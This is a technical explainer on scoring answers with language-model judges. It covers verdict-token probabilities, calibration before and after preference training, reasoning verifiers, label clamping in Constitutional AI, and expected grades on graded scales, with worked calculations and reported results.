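An early use of label-word probabilities as scores comes from search. In *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2020) fine-tuned Google's T5 language model to read a query and a document and output "true" if the document was relevant and "false" if it was not. The method, which became known as monoT5, ranks documents by the probability of "true" after a softmax over only the two label logits.

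Two alternatives, the raw logit of "true" and a softmax over the whole vocabulary, gave results close to zero. Training does nothing to make raw logits comparable between documents, because a shift common to all logits cancels out in the softmax. The failure of the full-vocabulary softmax is harder to explain. After fine-tuning, tokens other than the two verdicts should have very little probability, so this softmax should rank documents almost the same way as a softmax over the verdict tokens alone.

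monoT5 also shows how far a useful score can be from a probability. Nogueira and colleagues trained on batches with equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant documents. The program then reranked 1,000 candidates per query from a collection with about one relevant passage per query. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a score of 0.90 would correspond to a probability of about 0.009. This did no harm, since the search engine needed only the order.

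Nogueira and colleagues also tested whether the label words matter, measuring success by MRR@10. This metric scores each query as one divided by the rank of the first relevant document, or 0 if none appears in the top ten, and averages the scores over all queries.

| Word for relevant / irrelevant | 2,000 training examples | 20,000 examples | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| true / false | 0.238 | 0.261 | 0.355 |
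| false / true | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.340 |
| apple / orange | 0.217 | 0.234 | 0.358 |
| two meaningless word fragments | 0.163 | 0.151 | 0.348 |

The ordinary meaning of the label words seems to help mainly when the judge has few labelled examples to train on. With little data, "true" and "false" scored highest on average, although the confidence intervals at 2,000 examples mostly overlapped. "Apple" and "orange" worked just as well once the judge was trained on all the data. *RankT5* (2022) also found little difference between target tokens after extensive training.

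Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to a model's own answers, without fine-tuning. Their prompt shows a question and a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A). On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers from multiple-choice questions, the 52-billion-parameter model was quite well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

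Judging its own answers was harder for the model. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved AUROC, as we would expect if the examples mostly shift or stretch the margins. The examples may also have shown the model how often answers in that test were right.

Verdict tokens can also be used in process reward models, which rate each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. These models can be trained to print a label such as "good" or "bad" after every step, so the loss has one cross-entropy term per step. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) obtains the labels without human graders by having a model complete the solution several times from each step. One of its labelling rules marks a step as good if any completion reaches the right final answer, while another uses the share of completions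 that do. The choice of rule greatly affects what the score means. If each completion from a step has a 20% chance of success, the second rule gives an average target of 0.20. With eight completions, the first rule has a probability of $1 - 0.8^8$, or about 0.83, of marking the same step as good.

### Calibration before and after preference training

Most judges are pretrained models that developers have then tuned to follow instructions, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the replies that people prefer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that such training harms calibration even when accuracy improves, citing OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, a common reference for this effect.

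Kadavath and colleagues also found overconfidence in a quick experiment on an RLHF model. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed it, bringing the probabilities close to the observed frequencies on three tests. They attribute the overconfidence to reinforcement learning, which tends to concentrate a model's predictions on the behaviour that earns the most reward.

A toy calculation shows why a temperature might work. Suppose training gives a reward of 1 when the sampled verdict matches the label. If a share $q$ of similar answers is right, the expected reward is $qs + (1-q)(1-s)$, a straight line in $s$. For $q = 0.7$ it is highest at $s = 1$, so the reward favours certainty where cross-entropy would favour 0.70. RLHF usually adds a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model. If $s_0$ is the starting score, the best score then satisfies

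$$\log\frac{s}{1-s} = \log\frac{s_0}{1-s_0} + \frac{2q-1}{\beta}$$

If the starting model is calibrated and $\beta$ is 1/3, training raises scores of 0.70 and 0.95 to 0.886 and 0.996. A temperature of 2.5 brings them back to 0.69 and 0.91, so the correction works well in the middle of the scale and less well near the ends. Real preference training rewards whole replies rather than isolated verdicts, so its distortions may not be this regular.

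Newer models show the same damage to calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models on MMLU. When the models answered the multiple-choice questions, instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131. Adding the chat template, the standard markup that separates user and assistant turns, raised ECE by another 0.027.

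The same experiment also tested P(True), which is closer to judging. The models assessed each of the four options separately, so exactly a quarter of the assessed answers were correct.

| Model | ECE, pretrained | ECE, tuned with chat template | Brier, pretrained | Brier, tuned with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.233 | 0.193 | 0.224 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.113 | 0.099 | 0.183 |
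| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.214 | 0.173 | 0.215 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.194 | 0.142 | 0.190 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.655 | 0.188 | 0.652 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.318 | 0.180 | 0.317 |

Calibration worsened in all six cases, though by very different amounts. A constant score of 0.25 would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the six tuned models have a worse Brier score than that. Llama 3.1 8B and the two Qwen3 models already had substantial errors before tuning. The pretrained Gemma 3 4B has a very low ECE, but its Brier score is almost exactly the same as the constant's. Its P(True) is calibrated mainly because it hardly separates right answers from wrong ones.

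Some of the overconfidence depends on where the answer appears in the prompt. P(True) was on average 15.8 percentage points higher when the prompt presented the answer as the model's own reply than when the user supplied it. A judge that receives another model's answer in the user's turn may therefore be less overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues reached a similar result with a different measure, the share of sampled answers that have the same meaning. Pretrained models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but instruction-tuned models were not. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the pretrained Llama 2 was well calibrated on individual wordings of a question, and suggested that later training may overfit to wording.

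Reinforcement learning cannot be the only cause of overconfidence. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that instruction tuning makes models visibly overconfident on MMLU, whichever tuning dataset developers use. In the paper's experiments, which fine-tuned models on example replies, label smoothing reduced calibration error with negligible effect on accuracy. Fine-tuning of this kind also minimises cross-entropy, so the loss function alone does not protect calibration. A likely reason is that the tuning datasets are small and consist mostly of confident replies, which raises the risk of overfitting and of a mismatch with later use. Fine-tuning on a large, representative set of correctness labels would meet the conditions of the original argument much better.

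The six models tested on P(True) have between 4 and 70 billion parameters, and their errors vary too widely to predict the error of an untested judge.

### How one training example changes other scores

Calibration on the training data does not guarantee sensible scores for new answers. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) calculate how a training step on one pair of answers changes P(Yes) for an answer outside the training set.

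At the verdict position, the network has condensed the whole input into a list of numbers $h$, its hidden representation. A matrix $U$, with one row per token, turns $h$ into logits. If training changes only $U$, the gradient of the reward is

$$\nabla_U P(\text{Yes}) = P(\text{Yes})\,\big(e_{\text{Yes}} - p\big)\,h^\top$$

where $p$ is the vector of all token probabilities and $e_{\text{Yes}}$ is a vector with 1 for "Yes" and 0 elsewhere. Following this gradient raises the logit of "Yes" and lowers those of other tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

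Now let the judge take one small step of size $\eta$ on a right answer with score $s^+$ and a wrong one with score $s^-$. When outside mass is zero, the general result in Razin and colleagues simplifies to

$$\Delta s \approx 2\eta\, s(1-s)\Big[(1-s^+)\langle h, h^+\rangle - s^-\langle h, h^-\rangle\Big]$$

Here $s$ and $h$ belong to the new answer, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large and positive when two representations point in similar directions. The new answer's score rises if its representation resembles the right answer's and falls if it resembles the wrong answer's. Training examples that the judge already scores correctly have little influence, because their $1-s^+$ and $s^-$ are small. The factor $s(1-s)$ is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but 0.0099 at 0.99, so scores near 0 or 1 change little.

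Training the judge to print "No" for a wrong answer can slightly raise the raw P(Yes) of a new answer if most of the probability for both answers is outside mass on "The". The training lowers the probability of "The", and some of that probability can move to "Yes". The new answer's verdict score still falls when the judge's representations of the two answers point in similar directions, because the logit of "No" rises relative to that of "Yes".

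The wording of the answers enters the formula only through the representations. Implicit reward models, by contrast, score an answer by how much more probable its own tokens are under the trained model than under a reference model. Razin and colleagues trained implicit models and models with a separate numerical output to prefer replies that agree with a statement. Both kinds were perfectly accurate on the original replies, but on paraphrases the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, while the models with a numerical output were always right. They report that their main conclusions for models with a numerical output also hold for verdict-token rewards.

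In tests with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, models with a numerical output did better on paraphrased or translated answers, but implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics or code. The formula assumes fixed representations, but its main predictions matched the results of experiments that trained the whole network.

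How a verdict-token judge generalises depends heavily on which answers the network represents as similar. If a polished wrong proof has nearly the same representation as a correct one, training that raises the correct proof's score will tend to raise the wrong proof's score too.

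## Judges that write out reasoning before the verdict

A judge that must answer "Yes" or "No" immediately has a single pass through the network to tell a polished but wrong proof from a correct one. Many developers let the judge first write a rationale that checks the answer step by step. The rationale can expose errors that a direct judge misses. It also changes what the verdict score measures, because the probability of "Yes" now depends on the rationale as well as the answer being judged.

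### One rationale is one draw

Let $x$ be the question, $y$ the answer being judged and $c$ a rationale. The score after the rationale is $s(c) = P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, c)$, and the rationale usually determines the verdict. If it ends with "so step 3 is wrong", the judge will almost always answer "No", so the score is close to 0 whether or not the objection is sound.

The judge's overall probability of a favourable verdict is the average over all the rationales it might have written, each weighted by its own probability:

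$$\bar s = \sum_c P(c \mid x, y)\, s(c)$$

Nobody can compute this sum in full, so a program samples some rationales and averages their scores. If six of eight sampled rationales end at 0.99 and two at 0.02, the average is 0.7475. A program that samples only one rationale would get either 0.99 or 0.02.

If 75% of all the judge's rationales end at 0.99 and the rest at 0.02, a single reading has a standard deviation of 0.42. The average of $K$ readings has a standard error of $0.42/\sqrt{K}$, which is 0.15 for eight rationales and 0.07 for 32. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 1,760 rationales.

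Noise of this size affects which answer is selected. Suppose only half of a second answer's rationales end at 0.99 and the other half at 0.02. With one rationale per answer and ties broken at random, the program picks the answer with the higher overall probability 62.5% of the time. With eight rationales per answer it does so 85% of the time, and with 32 about 98%.

After a rationale, reading the token probability adds little to the printed verdict. The variance of one sampled verdict, counted as 1 or 0, has two parts:

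$$\bar s(1-\bar s) = \operatorname{Var}[s(c)] + \mathbb{E}\big[s(c)(1-s(c))\big]$$

A sampled verdict varies partly because rationales differ and partly because the verdict token is chosen at random once the rationale is finished. In the example, the total variance is 0.1887, of which 0.1764 comes from the rationales and 0.0123 from the choice of token. Reading the probability instead of sampling the verdict removes only the variance from the token choice, about 7% of the total. A direct judge with a score of 0.7475 writes no rationale, so reading the probability removes all of the variance.

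Programs should average the probabilities rather than the log-odds margins. The eight margins in the example average 2.47, which corresponds to a score of 0.92. If the six favourable rationales ended at 0.9999 instead of 0.99, the average probability would rise only from 0.748 to 0.755, but the score from averaged margins would rise from 0.92 to 0.997.

Averaging removes only the errors that differ from one rationale to the next. If the judge overlooks the same mistake every time, the score after each rationale will be near 1, and so will the average. The average can also differ from the score the same judge gives without reasoning, since the two come from different prompts and different information. *CALIBER* (2026) draws a similar distinction for models that solve problems. Confidence before reasoning estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem, while confidence afterwards estimates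 how likely its specific answer is to be right. The paper therefore trains the two estimates on different targets.

### Generative verifiers

The best-known test of both kinds of judge is the 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues that supplied the Yes/No prompt at the start. The score of their direct verifier is the probability of "Yes" after that prompt, here called $I$:

$$r_{\text{direct}}(x, y) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I)$$

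The reasoning verifier starts from another instruction, $I_{\text{CoT}}$, "Let's verify step by step", where CoT stands for chain of thought, the usual name for written reasoning. It writes a rationale, and the program then appends $I$ and reads the probability of "Yes". The final score is the average over $K$ sampled rationales:

$$r_K(x, y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p\big(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}}, c^{(i)}, I\big)$$

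Zhang and colleagues call this majority voting, although it averages probabilities and counts no votes. They set $K$ to 32 unless they state otherwise.

Training the reasoning verifier requires rationales as well as labels. For two word puzzles, joining the last letters of a list of words and sorting words alphabetically, a program wrote error-free rationales. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the rationales with access to a correct reference solution, and the researchers kept only those whose verdict matched the known label. The verifier never saw the reference solution. Both verifiers were also trained to write correct solutions, which improved their judging as long as these solutions made up a moderate share of the training data.

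This filtering probably contributes to the extreme scores. In the filtered data, a rationale that identifies an error almost always precedes "No", so minimizing cross-entropy pushes the score toward 0 after such a rationale and toward 1 after one that identifies no error. The data contains few rationales that end in the wrong verdict, so training does little to make the score less extreme when the verifier later writes a faulty rationale.

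The scores in the paper fit this account. One wrong solution takes $10 as the combined price of two streaming services that cost $10 each. A discriminative reward model scores it 0.999, while the reasoning verifier's average score is 0.0015. On two other wrong solutions, the reasoning verifier averages 0.2498 and 0.438. These are almost exactly 8/32 and 14/32, as expected if every rationale led to a verdict probability very close to 0 or 1. In the second case, relying on a single rationale would have given a 44% chance of accepting the wrong solution.

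The verifiers were Google's Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues compared them with four baselines:

- a discriminative reward model trained on the same kind of right-or-wrong labels;
- an implicit reward model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO);
- an untrained judge that writes 32 rationales and takes a majority vote, which for the mathematics tasks was Gemini 1.0 Pro;
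- self-consistency, which uses no verifier and returns the most common final answer among the sampled solutions.

On the word puzzles, where the test lists were longer than the training lists, best-of-N accuracy rose from 5% to 45.3%, nearly matching selection by a perfect verifier. On GSM8K it rose from 73% to 93.4%. The verifier trained on GSM8K also raised accuracy on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, from 28% to 44.6%. On MATH, it also matched the discriminative model's best-of-32 result with 6.4 times fewer solutions.

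Results on mathematics questions from MMLU show that most of such a gain can come from having any trained verifier. The verifiers in that test had trained only on grade-school problems.

| MMLU subject | One answer, no verifier | Discriminative model | Reasoning verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
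| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The direct verifier did about as well as the discriminative model or slightly better, so using the probability of "Yes" as the score helped little by itself. The improvement came from the rationales. Averaging scores across rationales also helped, and on GSM8K two rationales were enough to beat a single one written with greedy decoding.

These results are for 2024 models on problems that were hard for them, and current models solve most of GSM8K and MATH without help. Researchers now test verifiers on harder problems and pay more attention to how much compute the verifiers use, as described below.

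### When a single rationale lowers accuracy

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that reasoning often made untrained judges worse. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B, a model tuned for judging, on pairs of replies where the preferred one was known. In one setting, the judge graded each reply separately from 1 to 9. Each reply's score was either the most probable grade (the mode) or the probability-weighted average of all nine grades (the mean), and the reply with the higher score won. A tie counted as half correct.

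The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a test with 2,985 such pairs.

| Judge | Mode, with reasoning | Mode, without | Mean, with reasoning | Mean, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

Removing the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 percentage points with the mode and 6.5 with the mean. With the mean, judges that gave grades did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. Across all settings, the mean beat the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons.

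Wang and colleagues explain this by saying that reasoning narrows the distribution. With grades rescaled to 0–1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's grade distribution on RewardBench fell from 0.103 without reasoning to 0.039 with it, and Llama's fell from 0.101 to 0.060. When nearly all the probability is on one grade, the mean is almost the same as the mode, and two replies of slightly different quality get the same grade. Ties explain most of the mode's disadvantage. Without reasoning, Llama's most probable grades tied on 35% of the RewardBench pairs, and the mean was still 69% accurate on those pairs.

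Reasoning did help when the judge had to name the better of two replies without grading them, except for GPT-4o on RewardBench. The benefit was sometimes very large. On another test, MT-Bench, Prometheus scored 75.4% with reasoning and 33.4% without. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two replies at once is harder for a small model, so reasoning helps more than it hurts by destroying graded information.

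The experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues differ in several ways, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues trained their verifiers to write useful rationales and averaged over 32 of them. Wang and colleagues prompted models without further training and used one rationale, written with greedy decoding. They therefore compared a full distribution with a single path through it, and they note that they did not try averaging over many rationales. Subject matter cannot explain the whole difference, because even on RewardBench's reasoning questions, Llama's mean grade was right 81.9% of the time without a rationale and 70.2% with one.

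The loss in their experiments could come from bad rationales or from too few of them. Averaging over rationales would restore the graded information if the judge's rationales disagree on close calls, but not if they repeat the same mistake.

### Clamped labels in Constitutional AI

Saturated labels had already caused trouble for Bai, Kadavath and colleagues in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They trained an assistant to be harmless using labels from a language model instead of from people. The labelling model received a conversation, two possible replies and a principle, such as choosing the less harmful reply, and assigned probabilities to "(A)" and "(B)". The normalised probabilities became the targets for a preference model, a discriminative reward model that supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

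When the labelling model did not write out its reasoning, these soft labels gave much better results than labels of 0 and 1. Bai and colleagues suspect this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated. When the model reasoned first, its text typically stated which reply was better, so the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. They note that graded labels would have required several rationales per comparison. Instead, they clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a set range with the nearest limit. A range of 20% to 80% improved results slightly, and 40% to 60% improved them further. Without clamping, the trained assistant learned to give more extreme responses.

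Clamping greatly reduces the score gap that the preference model is trained toward. The model's loss is again cross-entropy, so if $p$ is the target probability for reply A, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. For a label of 0.99, that gap is 4.60. Clamping at 80% reduces it to 1.39, and clamping at 60% reduces it to 0.41.

Clamping cannot recover the graded information that a single rationale has lost, since labels of 0.70 and 0.99 both become 0.60, but the preference model can recover some of it by averaging over many similar comparisons. If 75% of the rationales for one kind of comparison favour A and the rest favour B, the clamped labels average 0.55 and the best gap is 0.20, half as large as when all the rationales agree. The effect resembles very strong label smoothing.

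Bai and colleagues describe the improvement as qualitative, and the two labelling methods also used different models. The labels without reasoning came from a pretrained model, and those with reasoning came from a model trained with RLHF, which can itself cause overconfidence. The assistant trained on labels with reasoning seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on labels without it.

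### Calibration of reasoning judges

Averaging over rationales gives a graded score, but the score may not match how often the judge is right. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, measured this for judges that reason before choosing between two responses. They sampled ten judgments per pair at a temperature of 0.7, took the most frequent verdict and used its share of the votes as the confidence. This differs from averaging the verdict probabilities, but the two should nearly agree when each rationale makes its verdict almost certain. The table gives the ECE of the vote shares. The first two columns come from one dataset, with pairs labelled by correctness and by human preference. The J1 models are versions fine-tuned for judging.

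| Judge | Correctness pairs | Preference pairs | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.154 | 0.143 | 0.171 | 0.059 |
| Llama 70B | 0.202 | 0.223 | 0.224 | 0.041 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.137 | 0.065 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.261 | 0.310 | 0.259 | 0.075 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.128 | 0.197 | 0.182 | 0.031 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.109 | 0.069 | 0.105 | 0.249 |

Most errors on the first three sets are above 0.1. The low errors on RewardBench are weaker evidence of good calibration, because its pairs are easier and a judge that is nearly always right can be nearly always certain without much error. On JudgeBench, vote shares were too high for a Llama judge and too low for a Qwen judge, so no single adjustment would fix both. On the correctness pairs, asking the judge to state its confidence gave a lower ECE than ten votes for five of the six judges, with about a tenth of the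 computation.

Longer reasoning may increase overconfidence. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested how well Gemini 2.5 Flash could predict experts' confidence in published statements, a task related to judging but different from it. On statements from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the model's overconfidence grew from 6% with no reasoning to 21.3% with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens.

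Reasoning also doesn't reliably lead a judge to label mixed evidence as conflicting. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested fact-checking judges that could answer "conflicting" but often chose "supported" or "refuted" when the evidence pointed both ways. Having them break the claim into parts before the verdict reduced this error for three of four judges, but it corrected only about half of the claims they had got wrong. For the strongest judge, most of the improvement came with mislabeling one-sided evidence as conflicting.

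Developers can also train for calibration after reasoning, as Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, did with a version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. Their verifier reads two solutions, reasons about both and writes a rating $v$ from 0 to 10 for each. They trained it by reinforcement learning with GRPO. The reward for each rating is

$$y\log\hat p + (1-y)\log(1-\hat p), \qquad \hat p = 0.1 + 0.08v$$

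where $y$ is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one. This is cross-entropy with the sign reversed, applied to a number that the judge writes down instead of to a token probability. A rating of 10 earns −0.11 if the solution is right and −2.30 if it is wrong, while a rating of 5 earns −0.69 either way. The best $\hat p$ is again the chance that the solution is right, so a 70% chance should get a rating of 7.5, and any chance of 90% or more should get 10.

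Before training, the model rated most solutions 10, although only about half of them were correct. After training, it used more of the scale, and accuracy at each rating came much closer to what perfect calibration would give. Garg and colleagues show this in a chart but give no calibration error, so their result is hard to compare with the figures for vote shares.

### Accuracy against computing cost

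Unlike a direct judge, a reasoning judge has to generate its reasoning token by token. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) allowed their trained verifiers up to 2,048 tokens per rationale, so verifying one answer with 32 rationales can take about 65,000 tokens.

They asked whether that computing power would be better spent on more solutions. If a rationale costs $\lambda$ times as much as a solution, then $S$ solutions with $V$ rationales each cost

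$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

in units of one solution. With $\lambda = 2$, as in their main experiments, checking 16 solutions with 32 rationales each costs as much as generating 1,040 solutions.

Counting only the number of solutions, a Llama 3.1 8B verifier with 32 rationales matched self-consistency on MATH with a quarter as many solutions. When Singhi and colleagues included the compute used to generate the rationales, the verifier needed 8 times as much compute as self-consistency to match it, and 128 times as much to beat its best result by 3.8%. The verifier helped most on the hardest problems, with relative gains of up to 30%, because a good verifier, unlike a majority vote, can pick out a correct answer that is rare among the samples. Singhi and colleagues also found that counting "Yes" verdicts worked well in place of averaging probabilities, as expected for saturated scores from the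 variance calculation above.

Self-consistency works only when final answers can be compared automatically. For essays or advice, the alternative to a reasoning judge is a direct one, and Wang and colleagues' results favour the direct judge for grading single replies, at least when the budget allows only one rationale. Reasoning is easier to justify when the verdict depends on checking steps, as in mathematics, and when the developer can average over several rationales. A reward taken from a single rationale is close to a hard reward and so produces many ties.

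Some of the extra computation can be avoided. Singhi and colleagues found that, as compute budgets grow, the number of solutions should increase 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of rationales per solution. Garg and colleagues save tokens by having the verifier rate two solutions first and generating more only if both appear to be wrong. With solutions from Qwen3 32B, this method reached 77% accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, using 75% as many tokens as self-consistency.

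## Graded scales, paired comparisons and lists of criteria

Many answers are not simply right or wrong, so developers who score summaries, essays or images ask a judge for a grade, a comparison with another answer, or a verdict on each item in a list of criteria. The calculation for two label words extends to all three, but it needs assumptions that a Yes/No score doesn't.

### Averaging over grades

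If a judge grades on a scale, the program can read the probability of every grade $g$ and average the grades' values $v_g$:

$$S = \frac{\sum_g v_g\, P(g)}{\sum_g P(g)}$$

G-Eval, a 2023 framework for grading text, uses a scale from 1 to 5. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge first writes a list of evaluation steps, for example for the coherence of a summary. The program then averages the possible grades, weighting each by its probability after those steps. The verdict score is the same kind of average, with "Yes" worth 1 and "No" worth 0.

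Two invented summaries show what the average adds to the printed grade.

| | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Outside mass | Most probable grade | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.56 |
| Summary 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 4 | 4.16 |

A program that stores only the most probable grade would record a tie. Finally, G-Eval divides the average by the highest grade, which gives 0.71 and 0.83. Because the lowest grade is 1, the resulting scores cannot fall below 0.2. The alternative $(S-1)/4$ uses the full range from 0 to 1 and produces the same GRPO advantages.

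If a probability-weighted score isn't divided by the total probability of the grades, any probability on other tokens lowers it. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) omits this division. It has GPT-4o grade replies from 0 to 100 for how well they respect human values, then multiplies each grade by its probability and adds the results. In the paper's example, 60% on "30" and 40% on "40" give a score of 34. If a tenth of the probability went to other tokens, leaving 54% and 36%, the score would be 30.6, as if the missing tenth were a grade of 0. A formatting problem would then make a reply look more harmful than the judge's grades imply.

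When an interface returns no probabilities, a program can estimate them by sampling. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) runs G-Eval 20 times at temperature 1 to do this. Summary 1's grades have a standard deviation of 0.87, so an average of 20 samples would have a standard error of about 0.19.

### Words as grades

Q-Align, a model that rates images and videos, uses the words "bad", "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent" instead of numerals. These are standard rating levels of the International Telecommunication Union, as *Q-SiT* (2025) notes. The training data contain mean opinion scores, which are averages of many people's ratings. *AIS 2024 Challenge on Video Quality Assessment of User-Generated Content* (2024) gives the rule that turns a score $s$ into a word, where $m$ and $M$ are the lowest and highest scores in the data:

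$$L(s) = l_i \quad \text{if} \quad m + \tfrac{i-1}{5}(M-m) < s \le m + \tfrac{i}{5}(M-m)$$

The trained model then rates a new image as a Yes/No judge does. According to *Low-Biased General Annotated Dataset Generation* (2024), the program applies a softmax to the logits of the five words alone and averages the values 1 to 5, weighted by the resulting probabilities.

On a range from 1 to 5, each word covers an interval of 0.8. An image with a mean opinion score of 3.5 falls between 3.4 and 4.2, so its training label is "good". That word counts as 4 in the final average, although the middle of its interval is 3.8. Using the midpoints would replace $S$ with $0.6 + 0.8S$, which would change how closely the scores agree with people's ratings but not the order of the images.

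Training with only five words also discards detail, because images rated 3.39 and 3.41 get different labels while images rated 3.41 and 4.19 get the same one. Averaging over the words' probabilities can recover some of this detail. Cross-entropy rewards a model for matching the true label frequencies, so a model that cannot tell which side of a boundary an image falls on should split its probability between two words. Adding more words is difficult because, as *Next Token Is Enough* (2025) points out, there is no obvious word in the vocabulary between "poor" and "bad".

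### The assumption of equal steps

Averaging grades treats every step on the scale as equally large, although the grades only rank the answers. The scale in *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* runs from 0 for an answer unrelated to the reference to 4 for a completely accurate one. An answer with inaccuracies gets 2, and one with minor omissions gets 3. For many uses, the step from 2 to 3 matters far more than the step from 3 to 4.

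Suppose a judge grades answers from 0 to 4. It gives one answer a 2 or a 4, each with probability 0.5, and another answer a 3 with probability 0.9 or a 2 with probability 0.1. The expected grades are 3.0 and 2.9, so the first answer wins. But if the five grades are worth 0, 0.5, 1, 3.5 and 4 to the user, the expected values are 2.5 and 3.25, and the second answer wins.

With three or more grades, the values a developer assigns to them can change which answer best-of-N selects. This cannot happen with a Yes/No judge, because the average value is $v_{\text{No}} + (v_{\text{Yes}} - v_{\text{No}})s$, which rises with the verdict score $s$ as long as "Yes" has the higher value.

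### A 20-point scale for agents' work

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses expected grades to judge AI agents, which are systems in which a language model works through a task in many steps. The judge is given the task, one criterion and the records of two attempts, called trajectories. It scores each trajectory from 1 to 20 and writes the score as a letter. Letters avoid an ambiguity in numerals, since a first token "1" could mean a grade of 1 or begin any grade from 10 to 19. The main judge is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose interface returns up to 20 token probabilities per position.

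For each criterion $c$ and repeated evaluation $k$, the program converts the letters into their values and adds these up, weighted by their probabilities, to get an expected grade $S_{c,k}$. The trajectory's reward is the average over all $C$ criteria and $K$ evaluations:

$$R = \frac{1}{CK}\sum_{c,k} S_{c,k}$$

The program then rescales the result to run from 0 to 1.

In one example from the paper, agents had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. The other agent ran the original query on a modified copy of the database, so its comparison was weak evidence that the outputs matched, and its new query failed the hidden test. Kwok and colleagues scored the pair 100 times. In its written reasoning, Gemini usually identified this flaw but described the difference in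 mild terms.

| Method | Correct trajectory higher | Tie | Correct trajectory lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable grade, 5-point scale | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected grade, 5-point scale | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected grade, 20-point scale | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Breaking the 88 ties at random would make the first method right about 56 times, so the expected grade adds information, though it also turns some ties into errors. The advantage of the longer scale is less certain, because a gap of 8 runs in 100 is only about 1.3 standard errors, and all the runs use the same pair.

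Wider tests on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks for agents, gave similar results. With one evaluation per pair, using the most probable grade produced ties in 26.7% of comparisons, while using the expected grade produced no ties and was right 74.7% of the time. Averaging 16 evaluations raised the expected grade's accuracy to 77.5%. In a separate test, accuracy rose from 73.1% at a granularity of 1 to 77.5% at 20. A single-grade scale could not rank anything, so a granularity of 1 presumably means that the program read only the most probable token.

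Kwok and colleagues attribute that gain to a better signal-to-noise ratio, which is the mean score gap between correct and incorrect trajectories divided by the gap's standard deviation. The ratio rose only from 0.775 to 0.799. If the gaps were normally distributed, this increase would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point, so most of the gain may come from breaking ties.

Expected grades can also show progress that a single probability does not. On 500 robot recordings, the rank correlation between time and score was 0.966 for expected grades averaged over five evaluations, and 0.565 for *TOPReward*'s P(True) score, which tended to reach 1.0 almost immediately.

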